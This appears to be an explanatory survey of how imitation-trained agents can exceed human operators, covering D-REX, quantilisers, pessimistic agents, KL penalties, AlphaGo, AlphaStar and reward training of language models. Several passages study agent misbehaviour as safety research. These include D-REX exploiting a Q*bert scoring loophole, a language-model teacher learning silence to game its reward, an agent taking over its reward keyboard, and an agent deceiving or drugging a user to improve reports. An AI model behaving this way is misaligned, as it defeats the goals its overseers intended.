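Suppose α and β are both 1 and the agent finds a new route that takes 5 units of time and 4 of fuel. Its subdominance is zero compared with a demonstration that takes 6 and 5, and 2 compared with one that takes 4 and 6, all of it from time. Its subdominance is also zero compared with a poor demonstration that takes 10 and 10, so that demonstration has no influence on what the agent learns. An agent that matched average features would aim for about 6.7 and 7 from the same three demonstrations.

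Ziebart and colleagues tested this on people moving a computer cursor to a target. Their agent's movements dominated 78% of the human ones. With a standard method that fits a reward to all the demonstrations, the figure was 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed selected poor demonstrations. They call their agent's result "78% superhuman", but it compares the agent with individual movements on a chosen list of costs, so the agent may still be worse on an unlisted cost.

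Shah, Agadakos and colleagues justified the method differently in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025). They start from Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, in which people facing a hard decision look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. A novice landing a simulated spacecraft may be content with a slow, jerky landing because the craft didn't crash. The agent doesn't know the novice's standards, which may change with practice or tiredness. But if the novice judges landings only by distance from the pad and amount of rotation, and the agent does better than the novice on both, the novice must find the agent's landing acceptable too.

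The earlier method learns weights and then plans with them, whereas Shah and colleagues train the policy directly to reduce subdominance. Their method can also compare short pieces of a run, so an agent can learn from a good approach that ended in a bad landing. They report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing methods, and competitive scores on the true reward. Being competitive is a weaker claim than surpassing, and acceptability doesn't require more, since a landing can satisfy every novice and still be far from the best one possible.

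### Ranking behaviour by adding noise

The agents that beat their operators so far all needed to know which direction was better for each feature. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, tried to get this information from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, D-REX, makes a copy of the operator and then deliberately makes it worse:

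1. Train a copy by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the copy many times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε, for several values of ε.
3. Rank the runs, with less noise counting as better.
4. Train a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better-ranked runs have higher totals.
5. Use reinforcement learning to maximize this learned reward.

In the fourth step, the network assigns a probability of eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ) that a run with total A is better than a run with total B. Training raises the probabilities the network assigns to the rankings from the third step.

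Maximizing a reward inferred from the ranking can make the agent perform better than anything in the data. Suppose the operator makes a simulated robot run slowly, and noise makes it run even more slowly. A reward for forward speed fits the ranking, and an agent that maximizes it may run faster than the operator ever did. Filtering out the operator's scattered errors can't achieve this, because a filtered copy only chooses among actions the operator already takes.

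Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which an agent is sure to surpass its operator. It applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, where the sizes of the learned weights add up to at most 1. With value on a scale where 1 is the most an agent can earn per step, the condition is

best possible value − operator's value > 2e + d.

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the agent's average features and those of the best policy. The error counts twice because the learned reward may be too low where the best policy goes and too high where the agent goes.

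In the coin game, the operator who flips a fair coin is 0.25 below the best policy. If the agent finds the best policy for its learned reward and that policy is to play heads, d is zero, so any e below 0.125 is small enough. The condition is easier to satisfy with a worse operator, since there is more room for error, but nobody can check it without knowing the true reward.

The theorem also doesn't show that ranking by noise makes e small. In a separate, simplified calculation, Brown and colleagues find that each correct comparison between randomly chosen runs rules out about half the remaining wrong rewards, so ten comparisons would rule out 99.9%. They acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice. D-REX's comparisons come from one particular copy, and are correct only if noise makes that copy perform worse.

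Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. An operator who plays heads 60% of the time earns 0.8 on average, and noise moves the copy of this operator towards an even split, which earns 0.75. D-REX ranks the noisier runs lower. These runs contain fewer heads, so the learned reward favours heads and the agent earns 1. If the operator always plays tails, noise raises the copy's average from 0.5 towards 0.75. D-REX still ranks the noisier runs lower, so the learned reward favours tails and the agent always plays tails.

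Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the operator does better than random play. That assumption isn't quite enough, because an operator who is good overall may still have one bad habit that random actions would break, such as getting stuck against a wall. To argue that noise makes the copy worse, they also assume that the copy is equally likely to take the best action in every state and that its actions don't affect which states come next. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains.

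The tests used two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with partly trained programs as the operators. D-REX outscored the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On a simulated running robot it scored 973, against 188 for the demonstration, and in the game Breakout it scored 95 against 59. In Pong it scored −9.5, far below the operator's average of 3.7.

Two features of these results make the method look better than it is. Each score is the best of three training runs, and the researchers picked the best run using the true score, which an agent that is never told the reward doesn't have. In the game Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. That surpasses the operator on points, but perhaps not at playing the game as its designers intended.

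Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, derive a condition for surpassing the operator that doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. They assume that the operator misjudges each action's reward by a random amount, drawn afresh for every choice. Under the noise distribution they use, the operator takes an action with probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the most reward obtainable after that action and λ measures the operator's skill. The operator's errors are then all scattered, and the best action is always the most likely one, so an agent that copied the operator's most likely action would already be perfect with unlimited data.

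### Operators held back by their controls

Some operators know what to do but can't demonstrate it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who steer a robot arm with a controller that moves it along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all its axes at once. This reverses Christiano's example, in which the robot was too slow to stack blocks the way a person does.

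In one approach, the agent learns from demonstrations how close each state is to the goal and ignores the operator's actions. A state that comes n steps before the end of a demonstration gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, and the agent's reward for a step is the increase in this score. An earlier version gave unfamiliar states a score near zero, which discouraged the agent from trying shortcuts.

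Li and colleagues fill in the missing scores from the agent's own attempts. Suppose the agent leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it 4 steps later, at a point 10 steps from the goal. The three states in between are scored as if they were 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps from the goal. The scores now show steady progress along the shortcut, and the agent gets in 4 steps the reward that took the operator 10. The method fills in scores only between two states whose estimates from the network are consistent, and it gradually relies more on the filled-in scores as training proceeds.

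In a grid where the operator could move only up, down, left or right, the demonstration took 32 steps. The agent could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods averaged fewer than 32. In a maze where the operator could accelerate only gently, the agent averaged 103 steps, compared with the operator's 264.

People used a game controller to give 550 demonstrations of picking up a cube in simulation. Li and colleagues trained the agent in simulation too, then ran it on a real arm, a WidowX 250s. The agent finished in 12 seconds (11 in the abstract of the 2026 conference version), while a behaviour clone, trained to copy the operators, took 100. Li and colleagues describe the agent as ten times faster, though 100 divided by 12 is about eight. They did not compare it with people controlling the real arm, and the cube always started in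 one of three places.

The method assumes that the operator reaches the right goal and that getting there sooner is better. Those assumptions are reasonable for picking up a cube. But if an operator carries a full cup of coffee slowly to avoid spilling it, an agent that treats the slowness as a limit of the controls will spill the coffee. The demonstrations look the same whether the operator is slow on purpose or because of the controls.

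### Mistake or unusual aim?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The agent sees only the person's behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

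Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An operator who always plays tails in the coin game may want tails and be good at getting it, want heads and be reliably bad at getting it, or want nothing and play tails from habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so more observations can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows the operator's policy perfectly from the start, and the problem remains.

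Hedging doesn't help much either without further assumptions. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible, a result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose the rewards for heads and tails can each be anything from −1 to 1. An agent that always plays heads could have a regret of 2 per step, if heads gives −1 and tails gives 1. An agent that plays each side half the time has a regret of at most 1 per step, and no policy has a lower worst case.

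When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations of a person's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The explanation "this person always does exactly what they want" needs hardly anything more, because it defines the reward as whatever the person does. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also specify which actions are mistakes.

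Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed reward either. Someone who pursues R with a certain planner behaves exactly like someone who wants −R and does the opposite of what that planner outputs, and describing the second person takes only a few extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation already.

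Armstrong and Mindermann's objection doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because an agent can match the operator without telling the operator's aims from errors. But it applies to every claim that the agent can surpass the operator, because each requires what they call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the operator's aims or errors that observation can't supply.

A person can provide the missing information by ranking demonstrations from worst to best, as in T-REX, the method from which D-REX takes its last two steps. Rankings also provide information that even a perfect demonstration lacks. If an operator always takes action a, that behavior fits a reward of 1 for a and 0 for both b and c, even if c is disastrous and b is only dull. If a became impossible, an agent with this reward would have no reason to avoid c. Ranking b above c provides that reason. This approach assumes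 that people judge results better than they produce them, which is plausible for a gymnast's landing but less so for medical advice whose effects take years to appear. Brown and colleagues also note that ranking can be tedious and prone to error.

If it is known in advance that less of each cost is better, the ranking is not needed. This approach requires assuming that the list of costs is complete and that less of each is always better. Few people would dispute that a car should have fewer crashes. Such a list is harder to write for a teacher or a manager, and for some features, such as how much a teacher talks, whether more or less is better depends on the pupil.

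The remaining reply is to model human error directly. Most current methods assume *noisy rationality*, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones and their mistakes are random. Someone who sets an alarm for six every night, then turns it off every morning and goes back to sleep, doesn't fit this assumption. An agent that assumes noisy rationality infers from the mornings that the person wants to sleep. An agent whose model includes a bias towards immediate comfort can infer that the person wants to get up, and would then move the alarm clock across the room.

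Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer such biases and the person's preferences together. The method can separate the two only because the researchers specify in advance which biases are possible. Ziebart and colleagues doubt that this approach will extend far beyond simple laboratory tasks, and argue that modelling how people err is harder than learning to act well.

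People often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, which designers might be able to build into an agent. The agent would then learn from other people's judgements of the operator as well as from the operator's behaviour.

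## How far can the agent exceed the operator without doing what the operator never would?

A faithful copy of the operator would have used the loophole that D-REX exploited in Q*bert only as often as the operator did. An agent that departs from the operator's behavior to score higher no longer has that limit on exploiting loopholes.

The answer depends on what counts as something the operator "never would" do. The coin-flipping operator never presses the red button that breaks the machine, so that action has probability zero. A hundred heads in a row is very unlikely but possible, and an agent can produce that streak using only actions the operator takes all the time. A rule about single actions therefore doesn't limit what the agent does over a whole run.

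### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent follows the plan with the best worst case across its most probable world-models. It adds models to this group from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β.

Suppose the agent knows that tails yields a reward of 1/2, and finds a button that nobody has pressed. It assigns 90% probability to the button always yielding 1, 9% to it always yielding 0.6, and 1% to it breaking the machine, so that every later reward is 0. An agent that averages over the three models expects about 0.95 per step from the button and presses it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also presses it, because it keeps only the first two models and the button yields at least 0.6 in both. With β = 0.995 it keeps all three, so the button's worst case is 0 and the agent plays tails.

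An agent this cautious rarely explores, so it needs an operator to try things. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the operator at random, according to its current beliefs, and works out what the operator would earn if both were true. It defers to the operator if that exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the operator would earn 0.75, the agent's plan is worth 0.5, and the random amount is drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.125. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Unlike the boxed agent, which defers in order to learn, this agent defers when the operator might earn more, and learns as a side effect.

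Given prior support, Cohen and Hutter prove that any shortfall from the operator's value and the probability of deferral both approach zero with probability 1. If some pair of hypotheses that the agent can't rule out kept predicting more reward under the operator than the agent's own plan earns, the agent would keep deferring, and the operator's actions would test that prediction. The agent would then either learn that the prediction was false or, if it was true, include those actions in its own plan.

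Pessimism doesn't prevent this in the limit. Any world-model that keeps a fixed share of the agent's belief ends up correctly predicting the results of the agent's actual behaviour, so even the most pessimistic of these models eventually stops underestimating how well that behaviour turns out. Unlike Ebtekar and Cohen's later result, the theorem gives no guarantee for any finite time.

### Events without precedent

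Under the main safety theorem, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it. The event only has to be one that a program could recognize from the history and the next action, within the time and memory limits of the agent's world-models.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Evidence gathered before the event can't change their relative probability, so if the second model starts out c times as probable as the true one, it stays c times as probable until the event occurs. With a high enough β, the second model is always among the models the agent keeps. Any plan that begins by causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan, or defers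 if every plan is worth 0.

This fails only if the probability of the true model drops so far that the twin falls off the list. Writing w for the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

If c and w are both 0.01, then c × w is 0.0001, and a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.999999. The same β covers all events with a c of 0.01 or more at once, because each of those failures would require the same drop in the probability of the true model.

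Cohen and Hutter point out that w is less of a problem than it looks, because the operator can act alone for a while first, which raises the probability of the true model before the agent starts. With w close to 1, β = 0.9999 would be enough in this example. But c doesn't rise, because the operator's actions can't provide evidence against the twin until the event happens. If the twin takes 40 more bits to describe than the true model, c is about 10⁻¹², and β has to be within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1 even when w is 1.

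The agent can't tell bad novelties from harmless ones. It may be as reluctant to send its first email on a Tuesday as to cause a disaster, in which case it has to wait for the operator to send one first. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are never 0, so once the operator has sent the email and rewards continue, the agent can discard the twin. The agent may also repeat the operator's lapses. If a driver runs a red light without consequences, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same, although with a high enough β it still covers "running a red light for the second time".

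It follows that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action that the operator would never take. "Would never take" means that the operator has exactly zero probability of taking the action, but a person at a keyboard has some small chance of pressing almost any key.

Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. If a person types in the rewards, the evidence fits both a world-model in which the reward is whatever number is entered and one in which it is how satisfied the people are. An agent that averages over models might take over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from taking over, because the people would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and say the question is still open.

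### What the coin-flip theorem proves

In the coin game, the pessimistic agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1, whatever β is, so the agent surpasses this operator. But the guaranteed margin is tiny. The share is at least 1/2 + 1/(2K), where K depends on the discount factor γ. For γ = 0.99, K is 734 and the guaranteed share is 50.07%, which raises the average reward from 0.75 to 0.7503.

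The margin comes from discounting. Once deferrals are negligible, the agent's own choices are no longer random, so its future reward from any step is a definite number, and by the matching guarantee that number can't stay below 0.75. If the agent played tails at some step and then alternated between heads and tails, its value from that step would be about 0.749, because the tails comes first and counts slightly more. To reach 0.75, it must at some point within the next 734 steps have played more heads than tails, counting from that first tails. Nothing in the argument requires the agent to exploit the doubled reward for heads. It may well play heads far more often than 50.07% of the time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

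We therefore learn very little from the theorem about tasks where the better action is hard to find. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would outperform people on such tasks, but they assume that performance doesn't drop sharply as β rises. It does in the example with the new button, where the agent presses the button when β is just below 0.99 and refuses when β is 0.99. The safety theorem also needs values of β much closer to 1 than 0.99. Cohen and Hutter leave the comparison on complex tasks to experiments outside the scope of their paper.

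The theorem was meant to answer a different question, whether an extremely pessimistic agent becomes indistinguishable from its operator. It doesn't. Suppose an observer sees only the results of coin flips and has to decide between a fair coin and one with a slight enough bias towards heads. If the agent is flipping, the observer will eventually be 99% sure that the coin isn't fair, which would probably never happen with the operator flipping.

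The observer becoming sure is an unprecedented event, the kind a pessimistic agent is meant to avoid, but the safety theorem makes an exception for actions the operator chooses. Together, the two theorems imply that when β is close to 1, the agent brings the count of heads just short of what is needed, and the operator almost certainly plays the one that convinces the observer.

### Sampling from the operator's better actions

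A *quantiliser* limits how far it departs from the operator by the way it chooses actions. It ranks the operator's possible actions by a score and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the operator takes them. With q = 1, it is a faithful copy of the operator. As q shrinks, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the operator ever takes. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem quantilisers address, an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

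A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the operator, so expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody can say what the harm is. If the operator causes a disaster once in a million runs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 runs. An action the operator never takes still has a probability of zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has confirmed that any particular apple is good.

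A quantiliser applied to whole runs of 100 flips averages 54 heads with q = 1/2. With q = 0.01, it averages 63 heads and a reward of about 0.82 per step. A quantiliser applied to each flip separately with q = 1/2 plays heads every time and gets a reward of 1 per step, but the factor of 2 in the bound on harm multiplies over 100 steps to about 10³⁰, which makes the bound useless for the whole run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and a finite number of states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

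Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilisation gives a useful guarantee. True performance is the score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part can only subtract points, and subtracts at most 1 per run on average when the operator acts. The operator's runs average 50 on the score, and the best tenth average 80. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then loses at most 10 points on average to the hidden part, so its true performance averages at least 70, while the operator's averages at most 50. If the best hundredth average 95, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could lose 100 points, so it is only guaranteed to average at least −5, which is worse than the operator's performance.

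The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also add value without limit. If a teacher is scored by the number of exercises a class gets through, the teacher's best lessons may be among the lowest-scoring, and a quantiliser discards them. Carey shows that only plain imitation has any guarantee when the hidden part has no limit in either direction.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games with a deliberately misleading score, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human runs for each. The quantilisers did better on the true measure than an agent that maximized the score, which performed badly in all three games. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in Hopper, a game about moving a simulated one-legged robot forward. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee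 applies. The quantilisers were networks trained on the best-scoring runs, so they only approximated true quantilisers.

Two practical questions remain open. One, raised in *Embedded Agency*, is where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. The other, raised in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), is when an agent could set its own cutoff instead of relying on the designer's.

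Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of limiting how hard an agent optimizes, because the limit would restrict all of the agent's planning and not only the harmful part. The paper predicts a significant loss of performance, which the added safety probably wouldn't justify. It is more favourable to shortening the agent's planning horizon. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents using an overseer's approval and ignoring later outcomes, which prevented the agents from learning to game their reward over several steps.

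### Penalties for straying from a copy

The penalty that keeps language models close to a copy of human behaviour usually depends on *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of an action to the copy's, averaged over what the agent does. An agent that always plays heads for 100 flips has a divergence of 69 from a faithful copy of the coin-flipper. An agent limited to a divergence of 10 over the whole run can play heads 72% of the time and earn 0.86 per step.

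If the agent's copy of the operator were perfect, limiting the agent's KL divergence from that copy would rule out anything the operator never does, because any chance of such an action would make the divergence infinite. Limiting the total difference in probabilities instead would be worse, because an agent allowed a difference of 1% could use all of it on an action the operator would never take.

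But real copies of the operator are learned, and in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to a learned copy may not keep an agent close to the operator. Suppose the operator never presses the red button, but the copy was trained on too little data to rule this out and assigns it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that matches the copy exactly presses the button 0.5% of the time, so its divergence is zero from the copy but infinite from the operator.

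Unfamiliar situations make this much worse. The copy in their theorem averages over all computable models of the operator, with shorter programs more probable. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some event occurs for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. As with the twin of the true world-model, data from before the event can't count against it. If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the copy gives such twins a total probability of about one in a million. Once the event happens, the agent can behave like them while keeping its total divergence from the copy to at most 14, however long the run lasts.

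The pessimistic agent treats a possibility it can't rule out as a reason to hold back, but here the same kind of possibility lets the agent pursue reward in ways the operator never would.

Recording the operator for longer barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the simulated student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agent's divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 over the whole conversation.

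With an allowance of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, silence was the predictable continuation and used almost none of the allowance. Agents with an allowance of 10 learned to do this only part of the time. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the agents with an allowance of 10 in 85% of comparisons, and in 89% when the allowance was 20.

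An allowance of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the copy produces about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent probably differed more from people than from the copy. They acknowledge that Mixtral isn't the ideal predictor of the theorem, and that silence isn't simple for the reason the theorem gives. The experiment supports the claim that a small allowance can be enough for a lasting switch to a simple, inhuman habit, but it doesn't show that the habit would be dangerous.

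Their remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier. As long as that imitator keeps the true model of the operator, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the operator does, so the limit is at least as strict as one based on the operator. Sometimes the limit permits no action, and the agent has to ask for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The researchers also concede that the limit could hold back an agent that might otherwise go much further. They claim a route only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

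### Leaving the user no worse off

Kosoy's *Hippocratic principle* restricts the outcomes of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves. Under it, an agent should not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. Someone deciding whether to run such an agent or keep looking for a better design would then risk little by running it.

The formal version of the principle counts only losses. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely, and compared with the user alone, the agent gains 0.5 in one and loses 0.1 in the other. The agent is 0.2 ahead on average, but its expected loss is still half of 0.1, or 0.05. This expected loss has to stay below a small bound whenever someone measures the outcome, so a later gain can't offset an earlier loss.

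An agent can satisfy the principle by always deferring, but then it achieves nothing. Kosoy sketches a better approach, in which the user regularly reports how likely they are to have succeeded or failed by each future date if they continue alone. The agent then acts as a quantiliser over a short period, such as the next hour. It chooses among things the user might do in that time, favouring those that lead to a more optimistic report at the end.

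The agent could raise the report by deceiving or drugging the user, which Kosoy counts as failure. If the user gives failure in the next hour a probability of 0.1%, and the agent picks from the best tenth of what the user might do, the risk of failure is at most ten times as high, or 1%. Each manoeuvre has to be short because on a hard task the user may expect to fail eventually with a probability of 90%, and ten times that is over 100%, which sets no limit on the risk. After each manoeuvre the agent checks the new report and can start another.

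However, a hundred manoeuvres with a 1% risk each could leave only a 37% chance that the reports are still honest, so each one has to improve the user's prospects by more than its risk reduces them. Kosoy argued that the agent can choose settings that ensure this, but later wrote that the original proposal wasn't entirely right and revised it.

The principle also ties the agent to the user's judgement. In chess, many of the best moves look bad to people, and this agent would tend to pass over them. Kosoy accepts that it would play worse than an unrestricted program, but expects it to play much better than the user over a whole game, because it would keep steering towards positions that the user recognizes as good and could reach alone only with luck.

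## What have trained systems shown about surpassing human teachers?

Kosoy's proposed agent would tend to pass over a good chess move that looked bad to its user. Programs built to win games don't have this restriction, because their moves are judged by the result of the game. Several of these programs began by copying people, and their developers measured how well they played before and after they started learning from wins and losses.

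### Go, with and without human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned by imitating human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network to predict the next move in 28.4 million positions from games by strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan, on the online Go server KGS. In positions it had not seen before, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time.

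The copy was rated 1517 when it played without looking ahead. On the same scale, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS was rated 1298 and one that had reached 6 dan was rated 1929, so the copy was probably weaker than the weakest players in its data.

The researchers then let the network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the copy it had started from. Neither side looked ahead, so this gain came from the reward alone.

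A larger gain came from *search*, in which the program tries out possible continuations before it moves. The search prefers moves that have led to good positions so far, and adds a bonus proportional to

P/(1 + N),

where P is the probability the human-trained network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried nine times gets the same bonus as an untried move with P = 0.04. Human habits therefore determine which moves the program examines first, but what it finds there determines which one it plays. To judge a position, it averages the result of a quick simulated game with the estimate of a second network, which learned from the results of self-play.

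Search raised the rating from 1517 to 2890 on one machine and to 3140 on many. The multi-machine version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal games.

The search worked better with moves suggested by the original network, which was trained to copy human players, than with moves from the stronger network trained on rewards. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. The human games were therefore still useful after the program played better than humans.

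But they weren't necessary. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from the rules and from games against itself. Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training makes the network more likely to choose those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search. In effect, the network keeps copying a stronger version of itself. Christiano's idea of training an AI to copy an operator who has an AI assistant is similar, except that the stronger version includes a person.

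For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It played better at first and was more accurate at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Part of that margin came from better network design. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points.

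The table gives ratings from both papers. Their scales seem comparable, because the version that beat Fan Hui is rated 3140 in one and 3144 in the other.

| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of KGS players, no search | Human games | 1517 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | Human games, self-play and search | 3140 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, self-play and search | 3739 |
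| AlphaGo Master | Human games, self-play and search | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, no search | Self-play with search | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play and search | 5185 |

Silver and colleagues warn that human data may impose a "ceiling" on systems trained to reproduce it. AlphaGo Master shows that a program can surpass this ceiling if it also learns from winning. It used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, with human games and hand-designed inputs added, and won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. The human games may have held AlphaGo Master back a little, though the hand-designed inputs could also explain some of the difference.

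### Human data in StarCraft

In StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and combat, human data mattered more. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained their program, AlphaStar, to predict the actions in recorded human games. It then played for 44 days against a large, changing collection of other versions of itself, with winning as the reward.

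The researchers tested both stages against people on the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts and with limits on how fast the program could act. The copy averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The final program rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and was above 99.8% of ranked players. A researcher quoted by Garisto (2019) called it the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

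During the second stage, AlphaStar paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the original copy. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty to limit how far a model strays, but here it was meant to help the program explore. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so the reward discourages it from trying again. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Human players had already found such strategies, and the penalty kept the program trying them long enough to improve on them.

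AlphaStar therefore needed people for much the same reason as the reward-seeking agents that defer to an operator. It could learn from the reward which strategies won, but only after something had led it to try them.

### Does reward training add abilities to language models?

Language models also begin with human data. Developers train a *base model* to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further on rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the reward by checking the final answer or running the code.

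Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. Imitation can reproduce many human skills competently, in their view, but probably can't go beyond them on its own. They also believe that what systems can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", in a passage quoted by Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

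AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can surpass humans at a game by learning from experience. It is less clear that reward training works the same way for language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given a large number of attempts.

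Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Reward training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 16% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 98% chance of solving the hard one, while the trained model can solve only the easy one.

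The paper reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues. It also finds that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning, and that six popular training algorithms performed similarly. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning. On this evidence, reward training resembles filtering out an operator's errors, except that a checker picks out the good answers instead of a vote.

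Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A Go game has about 150 moves with about 250 options each, so a player who moves at random has a chance of about 10⁻³⁶⁰ of producing any particular game. AlphaGo Zero started as a random player, so it could in principle have produced its best games before training, but few people would say that training only made an existing ability more reliable.

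The 2025 result is more informative than that, because the base models found the answers within a feasible number of attempts. It suggests that those training runs had not taken the models far beyond what the base models could already do, but it doesn't rule out that longer or better training could.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a *curriculum*, which usually means that easier problems come first. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. It solves a two-step version 9% of the time, which is often enough to learn. If practice on short problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it solves the full problem 35%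 of the time.

Even if a trained model could only do what its base model can, it could still surpass any particular person. The base model draws on the writing of a vast number of people, and a checker can pick out an answer that few of them would have reached.

### Arguing faster than a debating champion

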